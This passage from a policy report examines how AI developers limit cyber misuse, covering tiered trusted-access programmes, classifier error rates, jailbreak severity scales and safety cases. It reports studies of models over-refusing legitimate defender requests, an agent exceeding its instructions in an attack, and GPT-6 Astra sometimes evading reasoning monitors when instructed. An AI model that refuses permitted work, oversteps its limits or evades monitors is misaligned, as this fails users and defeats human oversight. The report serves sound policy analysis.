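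Competitor clauses can let the least careful developer of a comparable model set the standard for everyone. Suppose two companies block 90% of harmful cyber requests, and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. If one of the first two cut its rate to 25%, it would still meet OpenAI's condition of having stronger safeguards than the rival. OpenAI's requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk is therefore more important, but it depends on the estimates that are hardest to make.

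Such a clause could in principle discourage the first company from relaxing its safeguards, because its rivals would follow and any advantage would be brief. This works only if the company cares about losing that advantage and its rivals tighten their safeguards again when the first company does. If the clause only permits weaker safeguards, it gives no company a reason to restore them.

It also matters who decides whether the conditions hold. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each provision of the framework allowed, encouraged, requested or demanded an action. They found that OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, can reject the group's advice and can make decisions without the group. At the time, the chief executive also co-led the board committee that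 oversees those decisions. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework lets him deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have already done so.

They also found that the framework demands no safety measures. This is less damning than it sounds, because they count only requirements that nobody can work around, and hardly any voluntary policy could include one. The finding about the chief executive's discretion is more serious. The chief executive would decide whether a rival's model is just as dangerous, and under competitive pressure would have the most reason to believe that it is.

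A competitor clause would be easier to defend if an outside evaluator first confirmed by testing that attackers could use the rival's model for the same tasks. The developer could then relax only the safeguards that the rival's release had made pointless, such as refusals to explain a published flaw, and keep the ones that still stopped attackers from doing something new. The permission could expire after a few months unless the evaluator renewed it, so the developer would have to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthened its own.

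## Giving vetted defenders more capable access

In the earlier example of four ways to release a model, vetted access was the most robust to errors in the risk estimates. Under this approach, usually called trusted access, the developer checks who a user is and what work they do, then gives them capabilities that it withholds from the public.

Like trusted access, a staged release starts with a small group, but the developer widens access as it learns more, until anyone can use the model. Under trusted access, some users may never get the full model. A general ban keeps the model from everyone, including the hospitals and software maintainers it could help.

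Anthropic's programme in 2026 had features of the first two. The company widened access to its Mythos models in steps but never opened them to everyone, and gave the public Fable instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit risky work.

### Promote, manage or deny

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, proposed "differential access", a strategy of deciding who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They wrote the report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS offers developers three approaches, depending on how risky a capability is:

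- *Promote Access* is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and actively encourages important defenders to use them.
- *Manage Access* is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- *Deny by Default* is the strictest approach, for the highest-risk capabilities. The developer starts by refusing, and anyone who wants access needs an exception.

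A single model may be used for cyber tasks with different levels of risk. Explaining a security alert to a hospital's IT staff is low-risk, checking whether attackers could exploit a reported flaw is riskier, and taking over a hardened network without help is riskier still. A developer can therefore set separate permissions for each kind of work, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with tiers.

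The strategy involves giving defenders capable models as well as restricting attackers' access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders. If hospitals never use a model, keeping it from a gang that targets them only preserves the existing balance, and only until the gang finds another model.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

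Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

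In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

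Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which at first gave professionals looser safeguards on its less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic added the Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. The terms below are from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026. Penetration testing and red teaming both mean attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

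| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | The same on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
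| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and declares that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. For Red Team Access, it must also declare that it conducts background checks, uses company-controlled devices and limits outgoing network traffic. A testing firm needs outside evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

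No tier permits extortion, denial of service, mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent research that follows the rules of a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reported flaws). Work for customers needs a second approval.

Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. For Mythos models, the default retention period is 30 days. If a victim discovers a break-in two months later, the ordinary record of what the attacker asked the model may be gone. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme with no data retention. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with automated monitoring of prompts and answers stored on the customer's infrastructure.

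The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove organisations that serve customers without permission. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, it loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

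### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admitted many more people. In its main expansion, in April 2026, it grew from a limited pilot to include thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI later made the programme part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products.

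In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work with general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research.

The difference depends partly on where a refusal comes from. OpenAI screens requests with filters and also trains its models to refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the filters but left the trained refusals in place. OpenAI tested this with requests for exploit chains, ways around login systems and other advanced work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters, which apply to users without approval, and only 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test deliberately used the kind of request least likely to be answered, so it doesn't measure how much Blue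 helps with ordinary tasks such as analysing malware.

The newest models have stricter access terms. OpenAI listed the following rules on 30 November 2026, when GPT-6 Astra already had several successors. "Reduced refusals" means that some safeguards still apply.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
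| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A freelancer with Blue can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but under the same safeguards as any other customer. The terms can change quickly. On 21 November, only Red customers could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but by 30 November OpenAI had extended them to Blue users in organisations that also had Red.

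Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, verify their identity, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key, which is harder to steal remotely than a password. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply or lose access. Organisations describe their security work and the systems they expect to use, and OpenAI weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber must complete an additional security setup and send requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

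After approval, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user must then turn it on. This leaves routine work under the standard safeguards. OpenAI monitors use, and approval does not exempt customers from data retention. The help page has no detailed procedure for withdrawing access. It forbids resale, use on systems the customer has no permission to test, and sharing Daybreak with outside customers.

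### A few defenders or thousands

Anthropic began with about 50 organisations, while OpenAI wanted to reach defenders of every size. Both companies expected attackers to get strong models soon.

Anthropic justified limiting access to a small group by pointing to the importance of a few pieces of software. A company that fixes a flaw in a browser or an operating system can protect everyone who installs the patch, including hospitals without access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so a head start for these partners was valuable. It also said that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

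OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) bases its case for giving defenders broad access to capabilities on the number of people who defend computer systems. It argues that access should increase "with trust, validation, and safeguards". Many smaller teams have nobody on duty when news of a flaw breaks on a Friday night. The case for broad access also assumes that identity checks and monitoring can keep most attackers out, and that small teams can use the capabilities they get.

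The best size for a programme depends partly on how well vetting works. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A quick check rejects 90 of the criminals and 20% of the honest applicants, so it lets in ten criminals and 7,920 defenders. A strict check rejects 99 criminals and 60% of the honest applicants, so it lets in one criminal and 3,960 defenders. For each extra criminal it excludes, the strict check turns away 440 more defenders. That is worthwhile if one criminal with the model could shut down a region's hospitals, but not if the criminal could do almost as much with a free model.

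How widely to give access also depends on where the weaknesses are. Fifty large companies can fix shared software, but they can't change a default password on a hospital's server. The ordinary weaknesses in the NCSC's reports are a reason to reach many defenders, though Brockman's test of his own website suggests that a public model can be enough to fix them. The evidence for giving thousands of people *some* AI help is therefore stronger than the evidence for giving all of them the most dangerous capabilities.

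Public models also refuse some legitimate work. Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A hospital analyst examining malware on an infected machine may need a model with looser safeguards, even if it is not the most capable one.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions have moved closer together. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it now accepts individuals. OpenAI requires separate approval for its strongest cyber model. The two companies differ mainly in how soon they were willing to trust vetting on a large scale.

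### Four applicants

A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in hospital software can get through the first check quickly. In AppSec Santa (2026), one researcher said that Anthropic's safeguards blocked their work in the morning and the company approved them the same afternoon. But a freelancer can't get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. Even a small testing firm that applies to Anthropic without an accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

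An identity check establishes who a freelancer is, which helps if the police need to find them later, but it reveals little about what they intend. A criminal with no record could pass it, and one working from a country that won't prosecute may not mind giving a real name. Capping individuals at the lower tier therefore makes sense, although it also denies more capable access to some very good researchers.

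A small hospital is eligible for Defense Access, which is open to operators of critical infrastructure. From 15 December 2026, it must also use phishing-resistant login methods and stop using long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use a model. These rules are sensible because anyone who steals an approved account gets its permissions. But a hospital that installs patches late and has no security staff may struggle to meet them, and would still need somebody who can use the model well.

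Such a hospital may be better off not using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a result, such as a patch or an alert. Users can't ask for an exploit because they can't send the model instructions. Once Anthropic has approved the service, a security company can also use Claude on the hospital's behalf and deliver a report. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, would help the hospital less because it scans a customer's own code, and hospitals mostly run software that others wrote.

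A foreign bank may be denied access because of its government. Anthropic said in its *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October, that it considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to other uses, and the risk that an authority compels the organisation to provide access. A bank could have excellent security and still fail because its country's intelligence service can demand the use of its systems. Banks that run payment infrastructure might want Specialized Access, and the US government takes part in reviewing those applications. All eight financial firms on OpenAI's first list of participants, including Bank of America and US Bank, were American.

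The hardest case for vetting is an insider at an approved firm. Suppose a penetration tester with Red Team Access, who has passed a background check and works on a company device, asks for an exploit against a hospital and tells the model that the hospital is a client. The firm has promised that someone with authority approves every test in advance, but the model may have no way to check whether anyone approved this one. Only people named in the firm's application can use the tier, which limits the number of suspects if the exploit is misused. The lower tier has weaker controls on who can use it. It has no default user limit, its listed requirements don't include background checks, and on a Team plan it covers every user.

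Vetting people also cannot stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the danger from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It recommends that Daybreak customers isolate the model, define which systems it may access, and use a review mode that can block risky actions.

### The June 2026 restriction on foreign nationals

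On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

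The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over such a narrow one would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

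This account comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute, and the government may have had information it didn't share. If the account is right, the request that caused the alarm was one a maintainer might make in routine work.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that had built Fable into its internal tools might therefore have to check the nationality of every employee whose work reached the model, even indirectly.

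The government eased the restriction in stages. A few days before the end of June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the controls ended after Anthropic added more safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

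Nationality is a crude substitute for vetting. As written, the order would have excluded a British evaluator or a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. In practice, it also cut off the American defenders in Glasswing, because Anthropic couldn't readily separate its users by nationality. Even if a developer approves the foreign bank, a government to which the bank cannot appeal could end its access overnight, so it would be wise for the bank to keep a second tool ready.

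### Private gatekeepers, excluded defenders and leaked access

Critics object that a few companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. These companies also sell security products. A start-up that wants to build a Mythos-based rival to Claude Security needs Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Even a fair-minded company may choose badly. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that developers can't see the whole threat, while the US government holds classified intelligence about it.

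Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who can currently only reapply to the company that turned them down. More government involvement would supply some of the missing information, but the June order shows that governments can also act abruptly and without explanation.

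Complaints that defenders were excluded were strongest at the beginning. Most governments and central banks had no early access to Mythos Preview, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened lower access tiers. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to a grant programme, and Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that secure open-source software.

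Credits don't pay for staff to read the results, though. After the first programmes began, researchers from the IAPS project argued in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations needed it most. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly treats trusted access as useful when combined with quick decisions about which flaws matter and an effective way to fix them. Products that return only a finished patch or alert are the best response so far, because they leave less work for organisations such as hospitals.

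Leaks become more likely as a programme approves more organisations. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Operators of broad programmes should therefore assume that some accounts will fall into the wrong hands. The NCSC has seen attackers buy model access from illegal resellers, although it didn't report that the access came from vetted-defender programmes.

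Supporters of trusted access can answer that a stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. Physical security keys, short-lived credentials and lists of approved network addresses also make accounts harder to steal or share. The damage from a stolen account depends on how much the thief can do before somebody notices. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in about 15 hours with its safeguards off, so a weekly log review would be too slow. A developer that admits thousands of defenders needs to detect misuse within hours, but it may have the fewest records to check for organisations whose data it doesn't retain.

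## Safeguards against misuse and tests of whether they suffice

Most people who use a frontier AI model have no special approval, so the developer relies on its standard safeguards to limit misuse. Suppose an analyst at the hospital network finds an unfamiliar program on an infected machine and asks a model how it survives a restart so that she can remove it. A member of the ransomware gang sends the same program and question because he wants to give his own malware that ability. The developer wants to help only the analyst, but the two requests are identical.

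### What each safeguard does to the two requests

The Frontier Model Forum divides safeguards by where they operate. Model-level safeguards change the model, system-level ones run alongside it on the developer's servers, and societal ones work outside the developer's products.

Some model-level safeguards limit what the model learns. A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability after initial training (called "unlearning") or train the model on false but plausible information. These methods are still largely experimental. If one worked, neither the analyst nor the gang member would get a useful answer. False information could be worse for the analyst than no answer, because she might rely on it and leave the malware running.

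Training a model how to respond changes when it uses an ability but doesn't remove the ability. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers that people or another AI system prefer. A model trained to refuse such questions would refuse both the analyst and the gang member. With "safe completion" training, it might explain in general terms how malware survives a restart and how to remove it, but leave out working code. That would give the analyst most of what she needs but be less useful to the gang member.

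Automated detection uses classifiers, programs that flag requests or answers that look harmful. Some classifiers are language models. A linear probe is a much smaller classifier that monitors the internal activity of the model answering the request while it generates the answer, so the developer can stop a harmful answer partway through.

A classifier that sees only identical requests from the analyst and the gang member will treat them alike, but both requests can go to a weaker model instead of being refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement that sends suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. For ordinary malware, the weaker model may be good enough to help both the analyst and the gang member.

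Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time, so it can tell the analyst from the gang member, though usually not at the first request. The analyst might also ask about the hospital's logs and a plan to restore its machines, while the gang member might ask about one hospital's login system after another. Human review is slow, and honest security researchers can look suspicious too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk.

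Support for outside defenders includes sharing intelligence about attacks and giving hospitals better tools. These measures make the answer less useful to the gang member, because the hospitals are more likely to catch what he builds. They do not directly affect either one's request, so they never block a defender's request. The Forum warns, however, that the benefits may reach only well-resourced organisations.

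### Why most flags are wrong

When few requests are malicious, even an accurate classifier mostly flags legitimate ones. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It stops 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so fewer than 5% of the requests it stops are malicious. The other 50 malicious requests get through.

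A laboratory test can hide this problem. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 legitimate requests, the same classifier would flag 950 of the malicious requests and 20 of the legitimate ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. A developer that reports only the results of such a test gives customers little idea of how often the safeguard will interrupt them.

Identity and context help because they show which requests are more likely to be malicious. Suppose the developer groups the same million requests by account and adjusts the classifier's strictness for each group.

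| Invented example | Requests | Malicious | Share of malicious caught | Share of legitimate flagged | Malicious stopped | Legitimate stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified defenders | 600,000 | 50 | 60% | 0.1% | 30 | 600 |
| Ordinary accounts | 390,000 | 400 | 95% | 2% | 380 | 7,792 |
| Accounts with a suspicious history | 10,000 | 550 | 98% | 10% | 539 | 945 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | | 949 | 9,337 |

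The developer stops almost as many malicious requests as before but fewer than half as many legitimate ones. Verified defenders benefit most, as wrongful blocks of their requests fall from about 12,000 to 600. However, 20 malicious requests now get through from verified accounts. If those accounts have access to a more capable model, these requests could do more harm than the same number from the public.

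The rest of a conversation also provides context. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6 in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model then reasons about whether they are safe. Suppose a second check reviewed the 20,930 flags in the first example, upheld 90% of the correct flags and cleared 95% of the false ones. The developer would block 855 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so nearly half of the blocked requests would be malicious. However, 145 malicious requests would get through, compared with 50 under the first check alone.

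### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

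The models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted generic or evasive answers as refusals, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. Their findings on permission are more useful. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for example as members of the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick. Some suspicion is reasonable, because the gang member can also claim to work for a hospital, but an honest defender may get less help if she says she is authorised.

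Verified permission can greatly reduce how often safeguards block cyber work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no approval. They blocked 46 under Defense Access, and the other four succeeded. They blocked none under Red Team Access, and the model completed 34. The exercises involved the kind of work that Anthropic wants to restrict, so the blocks were not necessarily mistakes, and the test doesn't measure how often the safeguards would block an ordinary analyst.

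A defender may need help before approval comes through. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), citing Axios, describes a two-day attack on OpenCode, an open software platform. Leading models helped the team investigate at first, but began refusing when the team tried to upload potentially malicious code. To continue the investigation, OpenCode had to get access through OpenAI's programme for defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security group Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to attacks while attackers work without such limits. Cisco sells security services, and one incident can't show how common the problem is, but OpenCode's experience supports Bianco's argument.

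Where a developer draws the line between acceptable and harmful requests explains some of these refusals. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- *Prohibited use* includes writing, improving or debugging malware.
- *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to limit them to legitimate users.
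- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large share.
- *Benign use* includes incident response and working out how a piece of malware functions.

The analyst's question and the gang member's identical one are both benign under these rules. If the gang member asked the model to improve his malware, that request would be prohibited. The classifier might still block the analyst's question, because Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

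The size of the margin is a policy choice. When Fable 5 returned after the dispute with the US government, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the jailbreak at issue in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin of Fable 5's biology classifier, so it blocks far fewer harmless requests.

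Independent testers have also found that Fable 5's safeguards stop harmless work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The drop shows how much a cautious safeguard can reduce a model's usefulness, though the benchmark doesn't test security work.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated purpose. They found that three frontier models responded differently to two requests for the same actions because the requests had different introductions. Their framework rates five things: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the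 answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scanning a private program for flaws contributes little to an attack, writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and running them against targets found online is nearly the whole attack.

The analyst's question would probably score well because it helps defenders and they ask it often, so the developer would answer it for the gang member too. This seems right, since refusing a common question would hinder many defenders and probably barely affect a gang. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings depend on expert judgement. They also acknowledge that many small requests can add up to an attack, so developers would still need account monitoring.

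### Testing the whole system

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether safeguards allow harmful requests or block legitimate ones, using three sorts of request: those the model should refuse, those that need a cautious answer, and those it should answer in full. Internal testers know the model well but may overlook the same weaknesses as its developers, so outside experts should also try to defeat the safeguards. They should test the system that customers will use, because safeguards that work when tested separately may fail when combined.

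Suppose four safeguards each stop 70% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.8% of attempts get past all four, but if the same attempts defeat every one, 30% get through. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same result in both cases.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these tests examine the model without the classifiers and other protections around it, so the full system should be harder to misuse. The prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests came from AI attackers trying to defeat earlier GPT models, which makes those models look worse and probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra did not simply learn to resist familiar attacks.

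OpenAI also runs a stricter test in which an attacker adapts over several messages and makes repeated attempts. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. If a model refused 91.5% of attempts and each attempt were independent, it would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time. Account monitoring should help, because ten attempts are easier to notice than one.

Safeguard failures also vary in seriousness. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious that month, but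 would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which failures to fix first. But like other estimates of marginal risk, the rating depends heavily on the baseline, which here is the tools attackers already have.

Government testers can provide a more independent check. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but Anthropic's summary is weaker evidence than the test results would be.

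### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Before a developer accepts the residual risk of a cyber-capable model, the safety case should establish at least four things:

1. The threat model covers the main ways in which the model could cause severe harm.
2. The safeguards work on the system that customers will use, even against determined attackers.
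3. The remaining risk is below a limit that the developer set beforehand.
4. The developer will notice if any of this stops being true, and can act in time.

The third is usually the hardest. In the hypothetical example at the start, the safeguards had to cut the risk of a major attack by 80%. A classifier that stops 95% of malicious requests may not do this. If the gang needs only one answer and tries 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, it has a 64% chance of getting the answer. If it needs ten answers and loses its account at the first block, its chance is close to zero. The safety case therefore has to connect the block rate to the steps of an attack.

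OpenAI assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns. Its scenarios for Astra include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI presented its evidence in an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

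The system card contains only a summary of that report, because some details could help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An independent evaluator could read the full report in confidence.

A good safety case also addresses the evidence against it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when researchers instructed it to. The company says these findings come largely from tests that push the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. This offers some reassurance about what Astra tends to do without such instructions, but less about what it could do if it had a reason to avoid the monitors.

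A developer could meet all four requirements by blocking every security request, which would leave the analyst without help. The decision to release a model should therefore also depend on how many legitimate requests the safeguards block in real use. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended and could interrupt work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity.

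### What remains when the weights are public

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover an open-weight model running elsewhere. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone running the model, including a criminal gang, can choose not to use it.

The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but refusal training leaves the underlying abilities in place, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can undo it. Removing the abilities should give more lasting protection, if the experimental methods for doing so prove reliable, though the analyst would also lose the help those abilities provide. Support for outside defenders works regardless of who runs the model.

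Open weights also help the analyst, who can run the model on the hospital's own machines during an attack without waiting for approval. Campbell and colleagues report that in the student competition, the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%.

A safety case for an open-weight model therefore can't rely on safeguards that attackers can remove. In the example with a tolerance of 1%, an open-weight model would have to meet that limit without those safeguards. The developer should also leave a margin, because better tools and training methods could later make the published model more dangerous.

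## Government and legal frameworks, and how far they reach

A developer can change its own safeguard policy at any time, and several have done so. Governments can set rules that companies can't change, but few official documents on AI cyber capability do that. A binding law lets a court or regulator punish a company that breaks it. A company that breaks a voluntary agreement with a government risks little more than its reputation. Technical guidance describes how to manage the risks, but companies are free to ignore it.

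Suppose a developer has trained a model that could take over the hospital network in the earlier examples and find many of the flaws in the hospitals' software. The developer's legal obligations then depend mostly on where it offers the model, and in one case on whether it publishes the weights.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order instructs government agencies and puts no duties on AI developers.

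It requires several agencies to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models have crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval.

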